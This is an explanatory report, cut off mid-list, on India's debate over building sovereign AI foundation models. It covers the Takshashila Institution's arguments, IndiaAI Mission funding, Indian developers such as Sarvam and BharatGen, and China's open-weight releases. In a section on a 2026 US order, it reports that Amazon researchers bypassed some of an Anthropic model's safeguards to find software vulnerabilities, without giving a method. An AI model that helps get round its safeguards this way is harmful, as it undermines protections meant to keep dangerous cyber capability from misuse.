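# The Takshashila Institution on whether India should build sovereign foundation models

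## What is the dispute about Indian AI models, and who is Takshashila?

Since 2023, India's government, technology companies and policy researchers have argued about whether the country should train its own large AI models. The government has decided that it should, and pays part of the cost. Researchers at the Takshashila Institution, a public policy think tank in Bengaluru, have questioned whether India needs to, given that foreign companies sell access to stronger models and some, many of them Chinese, give theirs away. Both sides want what they call sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run or control without another country's permission, but they disagree about how much of it has to be built in India.

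The dispute is about foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the best known. A language model consists of parameters, usually billions of them, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

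Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, gives an idea of what relatively small-scale training requires. It trained the smaller of its two main models on 16 trillion tokens, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). This stage, pre-training, uses most of the computing. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* lists two later stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for answers that score well. Sarvam used 4,096 Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The founders told Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* that 30 to 40 people work on the models, about 15 of them on the language models.

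Compute means chips and the data centres that house them. A developer needs compute to train a model and then for inference, which is running the finished model to answer queries. Inference costs continue for as long as anyone uses the model.

### Three ways to get a model

India can train models from scratch, as Sarvam did. This option costs the most, but it gives the developer a say over the data, the languages and the design. India would still depend on foreign suppliers, since the chips are American. Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan told Business Today, when discussing semiconductors, "We are not in that race today. We will have to import."

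A cheaper option is to adapt an open-weight model, since someone else has already paid for the pre-training. Anyone may download, run and modify such a model's trained parameters, though its training data and code may stay private. Sarvam did this before it trained its own models. Its earlier Sarvam M, with 23.6 billion parameters, was adapted from Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, according to *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. An Indian company can run an open-weight model on machines in India, and it keeps its copy whatever the original developer does next.

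Indians can also pay for foreign proprietary models. The developer keeps the model's parameters, and customers use it through a service. Most users are on these models. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that give ChatGPT 330 million monthly users in India by May 2026, Google's Gemini 229 million and Anthropic's Claude 72 million. Indians spent about Rs 112.8 crore on ChatGPT between April and June (a crore is ten million), while Sarvam's revenue for the whole of the previous financial year was Rs 45.1 crore.

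The worry about proprietary models is lock-in, dependence on one supplier that has become too costly to leave. Foreign companies have begun to address a narrower worry, about where the data goes. In November 2026, OpenAI said it would both handle requests and run the model inside India for supported workloads, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to process AI requests in India to meet data localisation needs* (2026). That may satisfy a bank's lawyers, but OpenAI still owns the parameters and can switch the service off.

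### From Altman's visit to the IndiaAI Mission

When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited India in 2023, he said the country shouldn't aspire to make foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis*. Indian entrepreneurs have quoted the remark ever since. Global Policy's *Becoming "Global AI garage" or "Digital colony?"* (2025) reports him as saying that such models took too much money and too many resources for a country like India to develop alone. His point about money had some basis. Indian AI start-ups raised $780.5 million in venture funding in 2024, against $97 billion in the United States, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The same article puts spending on research and development at 0.65 per cent of GDP in India and 2.68 per cent in China.

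Bhavish Aggarwal, the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, took the remark as a challenge. Within months he announced Krutrim, a start-up that planned to make products ranging from chips to chatbots.

In March 2024, India's Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with Rs 10,372 crore (about 1.2 billion US dollars) over five years. The mission has seven pillars and funds computing power, models, data and skills. Computing power receives the largest share, and Takshashila's researchers have criticised this allocation.

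Then, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Within days the Indian government called for proposals to build Indian foundation models. Global Policy calls the push for a home-grown language model largely reactive. The timing supports that description of the call for proposals, but not of the mission as a whole, because the Cabinet had approved the mission's $1.25 billion ten months before R1's release. The article wrongly places that allocation after the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had praised DeepSeek. The mission's annual budget did jump within weeks of R1's release, from about $66 million to nearly $240 million by the article's figures.

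The mission helps developers mainly by making GPUs cheaper. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's other co-founder, has written in posts that about 20 start-ups got access at a 40 per cent discount, and that the subsidy went to the cloud companies that own the chips, not to the start-ups (summarised in Tasneem Kanchwala, *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Free Press Journal). But the government's Press Information Bureau, in *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), describes "financial and compute support" for Sarvam worth Rs 246.72 crore, or just under 30 million dollars. Both accounts can be true if nearly all of that sum is the value of discounted chips.

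By July 2026 the government had picked 20 proposals for support, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), which covers Vaishnaw's statement to Parliament, also reports that the mission had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours across 237 projects. Those hours would keep a cluster the size of Sarvam's busy for only about three months.

The official reasons for this are partly linguistic and partly strategic. The Press Information Bureau argues that models for India must learn from Indian languages, local data and local conditions, and that building them at home safeguards strategic autonomy, a country's freedom to make its own choices without coercion by a power it depends on. These reasons are separable, because a foreign model could in principle work very well in Tamil and still leave India dependent on another country.

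### What Indian developers have released

Sarvam has gone furthest. On 18 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, it launched Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, which have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, which lowers running costs by using only a fraction of the parameters for each token. The larger model can take in 128,000 tokens at a time and the smaller 32,000, according to Open Source For You (2026). Sarvam released the weights of both under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use them commercially. Artificial Analysis scored the larger model at 18 and the smaller at 12 on its index of general ability, compared with 8 for the earlier Sarvam M.

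An upgrade, Sarvam-105B-1711, came out on 22 November 2026. Kanchwala reports that it averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). Sarvam charges Rs 25 per million output tokens, a little under 30 US cents, while the Google model costs 85 cents. (The social media post behind these comparisons converts Rs 25 to 15 cents, which makes the gap look like more than five to one. It is nearer three to one.) Among light, cheap models, this is a real achievement for a small team. Sarvam's model to compete with the strongest ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is still only planned. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that in July the company announced a model of more than a trillion parameters, which it intends to build from scratch in India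 and price at a fifth of what global rivals charge.

BharatGen is the academic counterpart, led by Ganesh Ramakrishnan of IIT Bombay, with partners that include several other Indian Institutes of Technology. At the February summit, it unveiled a 17-billion-parameter model for 22 Indian languages, part of its Param-2 series. Business Today reports that the mission gave BharatGen Rs 989 crore, four times the figure for Sarvam. By November 2026, BharatGen had become a government-backed company whose models were moving into wider use. Kanchwala reports in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* that it also had an advisory board, which included two former military deputy chiefs and had no decision-making powers.

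BharatGen is easy to confuse with BharatGPT, a name that more than one project has used. CoRover, a Bengaluru company that makes chatbots for businesses and public bodies, sells a product called BharatGPT. A research consortium led from IIT Bombay and backed by the telecoms company Reliance Jio also used the name from late 2023. BharatGen shares an institution and a lead professor with that consortium, but it is a separate, government-funded programme. It has no connection with CoRover's product.

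There were several smaller releases in November 2026. Early in the month, the mission published Soket Labs' EKA-1 and ZenteiQ's Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, which are both light enough to run offline on a phone (IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026)). On 26 November, Chariot Artificial Intelligence released Chariot-1, which consists of a language model and a speech model, both pre-trained from scratch. The language model comes in three sizes, with 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters, according to Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*. That title is wrong to call them the first, since other homegrown foundation models had come out nine months earlier.

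Chariot's most interesting contribution may be its IndicShift method rather than its models. Tokenisers designed mainly for English split Indian scripts into many small pieces, which makes Indian text slower and more expensive to process. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that this produces up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokeniser for the same text, and a gain of 5 to 8 per cent on Indian languages for the same compute. Chariot has made IndicShift open source.

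Krutrim, meanwhile, has mostly stopped building Indian AI models, which it was founded to do. Its assistant, Kruti, ran on a 12-billion-parameter model and could book cabs and order food until it went offline, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline*. The company cut nearly 200 jobs, many of them in the team that worked on Indian languages. It paused chip design in late 2025 and now rents out computing as a cloud provider, which has been profitable. Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026) reports a first annual profit and revenue of about Rs 300 crore for the year to March 2026, three times the previous year's and more than six times Sarvam's. One company's accounts prove little about national policy, but they suggest that demand in India so far is more for computing capacity to run AI than for Indian models.

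Sarvam responded to the same demand in November 2026 by launching Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models on GPUs in India and charges by the token. The launch set off the latest round of the dispute. The catalogue includes Sarvam's own 105B model, Google's Gemma and three Chinese families (DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM), according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). Critics objected that a company the state had selected to build Indian models was now selling Chinese ones. Kumar replied that Sarvam had bought the GPUs for this service privately, and that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country. That same week, Raghavan warned that reliance on foreign models could make India a digital colony (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026)). The two founders' positions are consistent if sovereignty means control over the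 machines and the data, but not if it means that Indians must have made the model.

### The Takshashila Institution

Takshashila's researchers have been working on that ambiguity for some time. The institution is a think tank and a school that teaches public policy to working professionals. Its AI research is part of its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, chaired by Pranay Kotasthane, the deputy director. Nitin Pai, a co-founder and the director, co-writes some of the papers. Bharath Reddy, an associate fellow, wrote or co-wrote most of them, including seven of the eight recent publications on the Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Rijesh Panicker is a fellow in the programme, and Arindam Goswami, a staff research analyst, blogs about AI more often than anyone else there. Shobhankita Reddy, Anwesha Sen and Sridhar Krishna also write on the subject. The group is small,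 and its members often write papers together.

The Takshashila Institution studies AI as a value chain that runs from data and compute through models to applications. It says openly that "we advocate for competitive markets and prioritise open technologies". An institution with those commitments will tend to favour open-weight models and be wary of companies the state has chosen to support as national champions. This does not justify dismissing its conclusions, but the arguments for them deserve close scrutiny.

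Takshashila's writings also differ in how official they are, though people often quote any of them as "Takshashila's view". The longest arguments appear in its publications, which include discussion documents that named authors put out for debate. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, by Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, came out in August 2026, and *Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion*, by Reddy and Panicker, in September. (AI diffusion here means the spread of AI use through the economy, not the American rule on chip exports that had the same name.) Policy advisories, which respond to government drafts, have the institution's name in their titles and are the closest to official statements. Blog posts are the least official, and the institution's *Blogs* page describes them as individual standpoints that "do not constitute Takshashila's policy recommendations". Columns in The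 Hindu, The Indian Express and other newspapers are listed separately on the AI page, as news, and are best read as their authors' own opinions.

Takshashila's AI page has a request for donations but no list of funders, so readers can't tell from it whether any company with a stake in open or proprietary models supports the research.

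## Does AI sovereignty require India to train its own models?

Takshashila's first long answer to this question was yes. In *Rebooting AI in India* (2023), Shailesh Chitnis, a fellow at the institution, argued that models, more than applications, would determine which countries led in AI. He warned that if India couldn't make foundation models, it would have to get them from large foreign companies and would see little of how the models reached their decisions.

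Chitnis proposed a for-profit company, BharatAI, that would work only on fundamental AI problems. Investors would put in money for a fixed period, say ten years, and get shares but no part in running the company. He had in mind India's big IT services companies, venture capital funds and wealthy philanthropists as investors. Microsoft, Google or Amazon would contribute computing credits, and the government would give preferential access to data. BharatAI would license its models or release them openly, and leave finished products to others.

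Chitnis put the cost at roughly $250 million over five years in his summary and at $265 million in his fuller estimate, which covers staff and computing. He expected no real revenue for the first four or five years. The sum was small even by 2023 standards. By the estimates he cites, Google's DeepMind had already cost more than $1.35 billion, and OpenAI had just received $10 billion from Microsoft.

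He wanted private money because Indian businesses spend so little on research that the public sector supplies almost two-thirds of the country's total. He also thought that universities were poor at turning research into products and could no longer afford the computing. NITI Aayog, the government's own think tank, had suggested 25 public AI centres and institutes, which Chitnis thought would get $6 million to $10 million a year each. (An even split of the $900 million he assumes over three years gives $12 million, which doesn't rescue the idea.)

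The lab was meant to spare India from depending on Big Tech's algorithms, but it would have trained its own on Big Tech's computers. This didn't worry Chitnis, because he expected America's rivalry with China to bring it closer to India.

Takshashila's later posts on sovereignty don't mention BharatAI. Chitnis and his colleague Bharath Reddy both cite MacroPolo, an American think tank, which found that India produces many of the world's best AI researchers and that most of them leave. Chitnis took this as a reason to build a lab that could bring them home. Within a year, Reddy (2024) had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in *Building the Yard*, that Indian companies "would find it challenging to create world class models", though he thought they could compete in applications.

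Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2024) moved further from the idea of an Indian champion in a longer paper, *A Pathway to AI Governance*. They called for a competitive market in models, from proprietary to open-source, and for government support for open-source AI with broad uses. They did want domestic cloud computing capacity for work that touches national security. They believed strategic autonomy depends on a diversified supply of AI's building blocks, whereas Chitnis had wanted an Indian lab to secure it.

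### Sovereignty as ability

The fullest statement of this position is the Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India*, a blog post credited to the whole research team and published soon after the February 2025 Paris AI summit.

Following Jacob Edler and other academics, the Takshashila team bases its argument on a definition of technology sovereignty as a state's ability to act independently and serve its people's needs, even when other countries act against it. This differs from autarky, which means producing everything at home, so a country can be sovereign without leading the world in a technology or making all of it. Much of the dispute depends on this definition, because anyone who thinks sovereignty means ownership will reject it.

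The researchers write that self-sufficiency in AI would take India decades, and that perhaps no country would be fully self-sufficient even then. Sarvam's founders have little basis to dispute this, since they import their chips. But even if no country can make everything, India still has to decide which things it should make, and those could include models.

Takshashila wants India to have "base-level capability" in computing, data, models and applications, to protect it if foreigners ever cut off its access to all AI. It calls this worst case theoretical, but thinks the same capability would also start domestic development that compounds over decades. This implies that someone in India must be able to train some kind of model. Takshashila doesn't say how good the model must be, which matters a great deal because a leading model costs orders of magnitude more than a basic one.

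Takshashila argues that India should deter lesser threats by becoming good enough at one or more layers, and embedded enough in global supply chains, that other countries would hesitate to act against its interests. This leverage could come from India's IT services industry and software talent. Takshashila admits that AI puts both at risk unless workers retrain, so the leverage may be shrinking.

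Finally, the team concludes that the state should focus more on enabling others to build than on building things itself, because India has low state capacity, meaning that its government struggles to carry out what it decides. For instance, the state could create a unified data platform for private companies to use.

The other recommendations follow from these premises. India should retrain its service workers and fund open-source AI research, including non-Indian projects. It should secure reliable access to AI through partnerships with the European Union, Japan and Australia. It also needs people who can evaluate and audit foreign systems, because the team thinks India must deal with the security risks of foreign technology now, regardless of when it develops its own. In the longer run, the team wants more spending on research and education, and policies to spread AI through the economy,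 which Takshashila's 2026 papers set out in detail.

### What the money can buy

The same post criticises the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Of the Rs 10,372 crore, 44 per cent (about Rs 4,560 crore) goes to computing capacity and 19 per cent (about Rs 1,970 crore) to innovation centres that build models. The researchers compare the total with the $189 billion they estimate Big Tech spent in 2024 alone, which is roughly 800 times the mission's average of about $240 million a year. They call the result "spray-and-pray", a venture capital term for making many small investments in the hope that one succeeds.

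Reddy had made an earlier version of the complaint when the government announced its computing plan, writing in Moneycontrol's *GoI’s Rs 10,000 crore plan for a ‘sovereign AI’ computing infrastructure* that building the computing infrastructure was not the best use of public funds.

The Takshashila team says the mission is spread too thinly across seven pillars, yet by its own figures two of them take 63 per cent of the money. Its real objection is that the money is concentrated on chips and language models rather than data and skills. "Spray-and-pray" more fairly describes the model programme, which has since chosen 20 proposals.

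The comparison with Big Tech shows that India can't outspend the leaders, but not that it can't afford a useful model, because the $189 billion also pays for data centres that serve customers all over the world. Sarvam is the obvious test of whether India can afford one. According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*, the company received a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore, then the mission's largest, towards six months' use of the mission's chips. That is 40 per cent of the Rs 246.72 crore that the Press Information Bureau reports, the same share as the discount Kumar described. Rs 246.72 crore is therefore probably the full price of using the chips, and Rs 98.68 crore the part the state paid.

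If so, about 11 million dollars of public money helped produce Sarvam's two open-weight models, and the larger one, after an upgrade, was competitive with light, cheap models. That looks like decent value. It is also close to what the Takshashila team says it wants, which is for the state to enable private companies to build the models.

The government has meanwhile funded the mission much more slowly than the headline budget suggests. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald, by two academics unconnected with Takshashila, reports that the government cut the 2025-26 allocation from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and set aside Rs 1,000 crore for 2026-27. The cut reversed, within the year, most of the budget increase that followed DeepSeek's R1. Together the two allocations come to 17 per cent of the five-year total, while an even pace would have been about Rs 2,070 crore a year. These figures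 are allocations, not audited spending.

This fits the premise about low state capacity but doesn't prove it, because subsidising rented chips costs less up front than buying them, and the mission had still deployed 38,000 GPUs before the 2026 budget, according to BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI*. The ratio of one to 800 understated the gap. India's revised allocation for 2025-26 was about $93 million, while Alphabet alone spent $91 billion in 2025.

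### Why Sarvam's founders want to build

Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan argued at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026 that India should build its own models. According to Business Standard, he said that each question an Indian asks a foreign AI system sends data abroad, where it helps train the model. As the model improves, more Indians use it and more data leaves. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this to colonial India's export of cotton and import of cloth.

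The loop is plausible, but it depends on where models run and who keeps the records. An Indian company can break it by running a downloaded model on its own machines, without training one. Sarvam sells this service. The comparison with cotton is also loose, because exporting data doesn't use it up, and Indian developers could still train on their own copy.

Raghavan's point about language is better. He says that most AI is "English first", that about 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language, and that AI for India has to be native to Indian languages and work by voice. He also concedes that foreign models have improved in those languages. But the tokeniser is hard to change when adapting an existing model, because the developer fixes it before pre-training. Chariot's single-digit gain on Indian languages came from a new tokeniser. Being able to choose the tokeniser is a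 real but modest advantage of training from scratch, and a small model is enough to get it.

Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model needs a different justification. Raghavan says it is for coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and additive manufacturing (3D printing in industry), which small models can't handle. Dependence would do the most harm in these areas, where Sarvam also has the most progress to make.

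The founders' larger ambition is to make AI available to the whole population. They told Business Today that they take their inspiration from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system that Raghavan helped to scale, and UPI, the instant payments network. Takshashila's researchers could cite the same precedents, because both are shared platforms on which private companies build services, like the data platform they want the state to provide.

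### The American order of June 2026

Raghavan's side got its best evidence five months before his speech. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department.

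Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was generally available. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

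The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays this down, reporting that weaker models found the same flaws in the company's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. The weaker models included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family that Sarvam also offers through its Token Factory. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

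Accounts differ on whether US restrictions on Mythos 5 had ended. Anthropic announced that the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended and that access was restored. But it had restored Mythos 5 first to a set of American organisations, and was still working with the US government on access for partners abroad. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that the US government kept its restrictions on Mythos 5 after lifting those on Fable 5 for India. Most likely, the formal order had ended but Indian organisations still lacked the approval they needed.

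When Anthropic announced an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, it limited access to about 40 organisations. All were American except a British government institute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, by Jaishankar and Bean, recounts that India was among the first countries to get expanded access in early June. The order ended India's access within weeks.

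The shutdown drew strong reactions in India. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes a proposal for a fund of Rs 500 billion a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Others called for India to use open-source and Chinese models. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) contrasts Raghavan's warning of "technological colonisation" with Infosys chairman Nandan Nilekani's hope that India could be the world's capital of AI use cases.

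### What the order does to Takshashila's premises

The order weakens the argument from deterrence most. The US government cut off everybody, including allies, in reaction to a security scare, and there is no sign that it considered how any foreign country might respond. Being hard to replace may help India deter deliberate coercion, but it offers little protection when a government acts without considering India.

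India's strength in services may increase its exposure. Anthropic says that Tata Consultancy Services, one of the country's largest IT companies, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees and building products on it for banks, hospitals and governments as part of their partnership. This gives Anthropic a reason to want Indian access to continue, but it wanted that in June too and still had to obey the order.

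The insurance argument still holds, but the team applied it to a different event from the one that occurred. It imagined India losing access to all foreign AI. India instead lost access to only the best models, for less than three weeks in the case of Fable 5, and kept nearly all the others. A basic Indian model would be valuable if all foreign AI were cut off, but it adds almost nothing when only the best models are unavailable. Losing the best models matters in cybersecurity, where a defender with a second-rate model may face an attacker with a first-rate one. The Financial Express reports that S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the government could test critical code with other models that were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. That is workable for most purposes, but uncomfortable when the code runs a power grid.

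That doesn't mean India should have built its own Mythos. Sarvam's strongest model in June was much weaker than the leading models, and the available funding wouldn't have closed the gap. Supporters of building sovereign models would reply that the gap is a reason to start, since capability takes years to accumulate. The Takshashila team accepts that capability compounds, so the disagreement is over whether India should keep a modest ability to train models or pay for an attempt to build a frontier model, which may fail.

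Reddy had already chosen between these in March 2026, three months before the order. In Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026), he wrote that India might not be able to build every layer at home, and that sovereignty for a middle power doesn't lie in building the next frontier model. He expected a few companies to dominate. He thought competition among companies from at least a few countries would be a good outcome, "even if none of them is Indian". India could then use an American model for one job, an open-source model for another, and an Indian one where it performs better.

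He also suggested the principle of "public money, public code", under which any Indian developer should be able to build on a model the state pays for. Sarvam had already faced this argument. Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, had asked why Sarvam's subsidised work was closed when privately funded start-ups were giving their work away. Outlook Business reports that Sarvam agreed to an open release after public pressure. Its release of the weights partly meets Reddy's principle, though weights are different from code.

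Reddy doesn't name Sarvam in that post, and Takshashila's researchers have written little about individual Indian developers. Of the many titles on the institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* page, one mentions Sarvam ("Public Funds, Private Model: Govt's Investment in Sarvam AI Sparks Open-Source Debate") and none mentions Krutrim or BharatGPT. The institution has doubts about the policy of building national models, but it has published no detailed assessment of the companies that build them.

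Takshashila has continued to work on chokepoints, the parts of a supply chain that one country can withhold from others. *Narratives and Chokepoints in AI Geopolitics*, by Reddy and Pranay Kotasthane, appeared on 13 October 2026, according to the institution's AI page. But the reply most relevant to the June order is in Reddy's March post, which argues that users who can switch between suppliers don't depend on any one of them.

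That was true for most Indian users in June. A developer who lost Fable 5 could move to an older Claude model or to a competitor's. But at the frontier, the competitors answer to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Switching from one American company to another protects India against a company's decisions but not against Washington's. To protect India against both, Reddy's "few different countries" have to include at least one besides the United States, and the strongest non-American models are Chinese.

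## Can India rely on open-weight models after DeepSeek?

An Indian bank that had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model could have kept using it through June 2026, whatever Washington or Beijing ordered. *Let's make China work for us, securely*, an Indian opinion article from July 2026, compares this with using a proprietary model through an API, which sends a customer's queries to the developer's servers. It concludes that the cheaper Chinese option might also be more sovereign if the model runs on Indian hardware.

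Takshashila's researchers broadly agree, but they expect China to restrict its best models eventually. They published a forecast of how and when this would happen, and the Chinese government proposed controls ten weeks later.

### What Takshashila made of DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the United States was already restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Takshashila Institution team, in a post on AI sovereignty soon afterwards, took R1 as proof that technology spreads despite American attempts to withhold it. The team saw open-source technology as a source of leverage for India because it undercuts dominant countries and companies. But the team didn't want India to try to repeat DeepSeek's feat, and complained of a "confused and incoherent narrative" about a single Indian breakthrough, a "DeepSeek-like moment".

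In May 2025 the Trump administration repealed the AI diffusion framework, a set of chip export rules that had put India in a second tier of countries. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* notes that controls on China became stricter at the same time. The institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) argues that those controls are failing, and cites DeepSeek as evidence that the causal chain of "deny chips, deny AI" is broken.

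DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it looks that a country denied advanced chips can still build strong models, because it trained R1 on American chips. These were Nvidia H800s, which are less capable than the H100s that US export controls kept out of China. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, accused another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, of acquiring servers with Nvidia's far newer GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes the accusation in a footnote. If the accusation is true, the controls did not keep all advanced chips from Chinese labs, and a country that really lacked them might not do as well.

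### The $294,000 model

Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy offer five explanations for China's open releases, and the first is that Chinese models cost little to train. They cite a Nature article in which DeepSeek said training R1 cost $294,000 and used 512 chips, and contrast that cost with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American labs reportedly spend.

The $294,000 figure almost certainly leaves out most of the work. The Nature article is about reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek applied to a base model it had already pre-trained. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, $294,000 pays for 512 chips for twelve days. Sarvam used eight times as many chips, and had a subsidy for six months, to train two models that are well behind the frontier.

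The same paper estimates that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million, nearly 700 times as much. That is close to the roughly $230 million the IndiaAI Mission set aside over five years for its model-building centres. The estimate may be too low. The paper's source for it is an article titled "Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending", so if the $200 million covers only the final run, a developer would need more than twice that for computing.

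Both numbers are useful to an Indian developer. The smaller one is roughly the computing cost of teaching a large model to reason when someone else has paid for the pre-training, and many Indian start-ups could afford that. The larger one is the cost of the pre-training.

American companies may be paying for part of it too, through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this, Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make its Kimi K3 model. Kotasthane and colleagues treat distillation as a main reason for the low costs, along with mixture-of-experts designs. They also quote Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, as saying that Chinese labs spend less than a tenth as much on training as top American labs and run six to nine months behind. If distillation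 accounts for much of this, an Indian company that runs Kimi still depends indirectly on American progress, and on American labs' failure to stop the copying.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

The paper's second explanation is prestige. DeepSeek showed that China could compete at the frontier, and the government made openness part of its diplomacy. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a 29-country AI organisation, WAICO, at a conference in Shanghai. The authors found no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough.

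Third, free models weaken the pricing power of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, even if they are only good enough for most commercial uses. Fourth, China can absorb the cost. Capital controls and state-dominated banks keep household savings in the country, which gives the state cheap money to invest. This money attracted hundreds of companies, and their price war pushed prices towards zero. Provincial governments also cover 20 to 50 per cent of cloud computing costs for training. India's 40 per cent discount is within that range, so the subsidy rate doesn't explain the difference between the two countries.

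Fifth, free models increase demand for other things that China sells, from solar panels to cloud computing. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to September 2025, and Takshashila attributes a significant part of that growth to developers building on the company's free Qwen models.

Some of these explanations conflict. Open release is cheap under the first but may be expensive under the fourth. The second assumes a deliberate strategy, while the fourth describes unplanned overinvestment. The authors reply that each can be partly true, and that Beijing may be exploiting a boom it didn't start. They conclude that the strategy is "overdetermined", with more reasons behind it than it needs, and therefore durable.

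But companies release the models, and no single company has all five reasons to do so. Alibaba and Tencent benefit from the cloud business, but the authors say that companies that only make models do not. The Chinese models that Sarvam, India's best-known lab, resells through its Token Factory (DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM) come from companies that only make models, which have the weakest commercial reason to keep giving them away.

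Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in a March 2024 interview quoted in the paper that if he had a leading model, open-sourcing it "would very likely be irrational", and that laggards were more likely to do it. Moonshot later released Kimi's weights, which Yang said helped it find customers who would build on the model. According to *Let's make China work for us, securely*, Kimi K3 has since beaten Fable 5 on some coding benchmarks. By Yang's earlier reasoning, Moonshot has more reason to keep its best model closed as it approaches the lead, even without a government order. The authors expect labs to face less competitive pressure to release models as rivals go out of business, but their forecast is about what the state will do.

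Kotasthane and colleagues reject one popular explanation for why Chinese labs release open weights, which is that US controls leave the labs too few chips to serve users themselves, so they let others do it. Citing Amit Kumar in The Hindu, they distinguish training, which needs a fixed number of chips for some weeks or months, from inference, which needs more chips as the number of users grows. A mass-market service may need ten to a hundred times as many chips for inference as for training. But they say Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity for inference. They add that Alibaba has the most chips in China and also releases the most models, whereas smaller labs often tried to keep theirs closed.

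The point about Alibaba is convincing. The claim of spare capacity is less so, because the authors also report pressure on Chinese cloud providers to raise prices, and the source they cite dates from June 2025. The answer matters to India because, if a chip shortage were the main cause of the releases, China would have less reason to release weights once its chip supply improved.

### When China might stop

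The paper sets three conditions that China must meet, roughly in order, before restriction makes sense for its government:

- **Domestic consolidation.** Hundreds of labs must shrink to between five and eight large ones, because Beijing can't coordinate hundreds. The authors think this is under way, and that American chip controls speed it up by raising costs for weaker labs.
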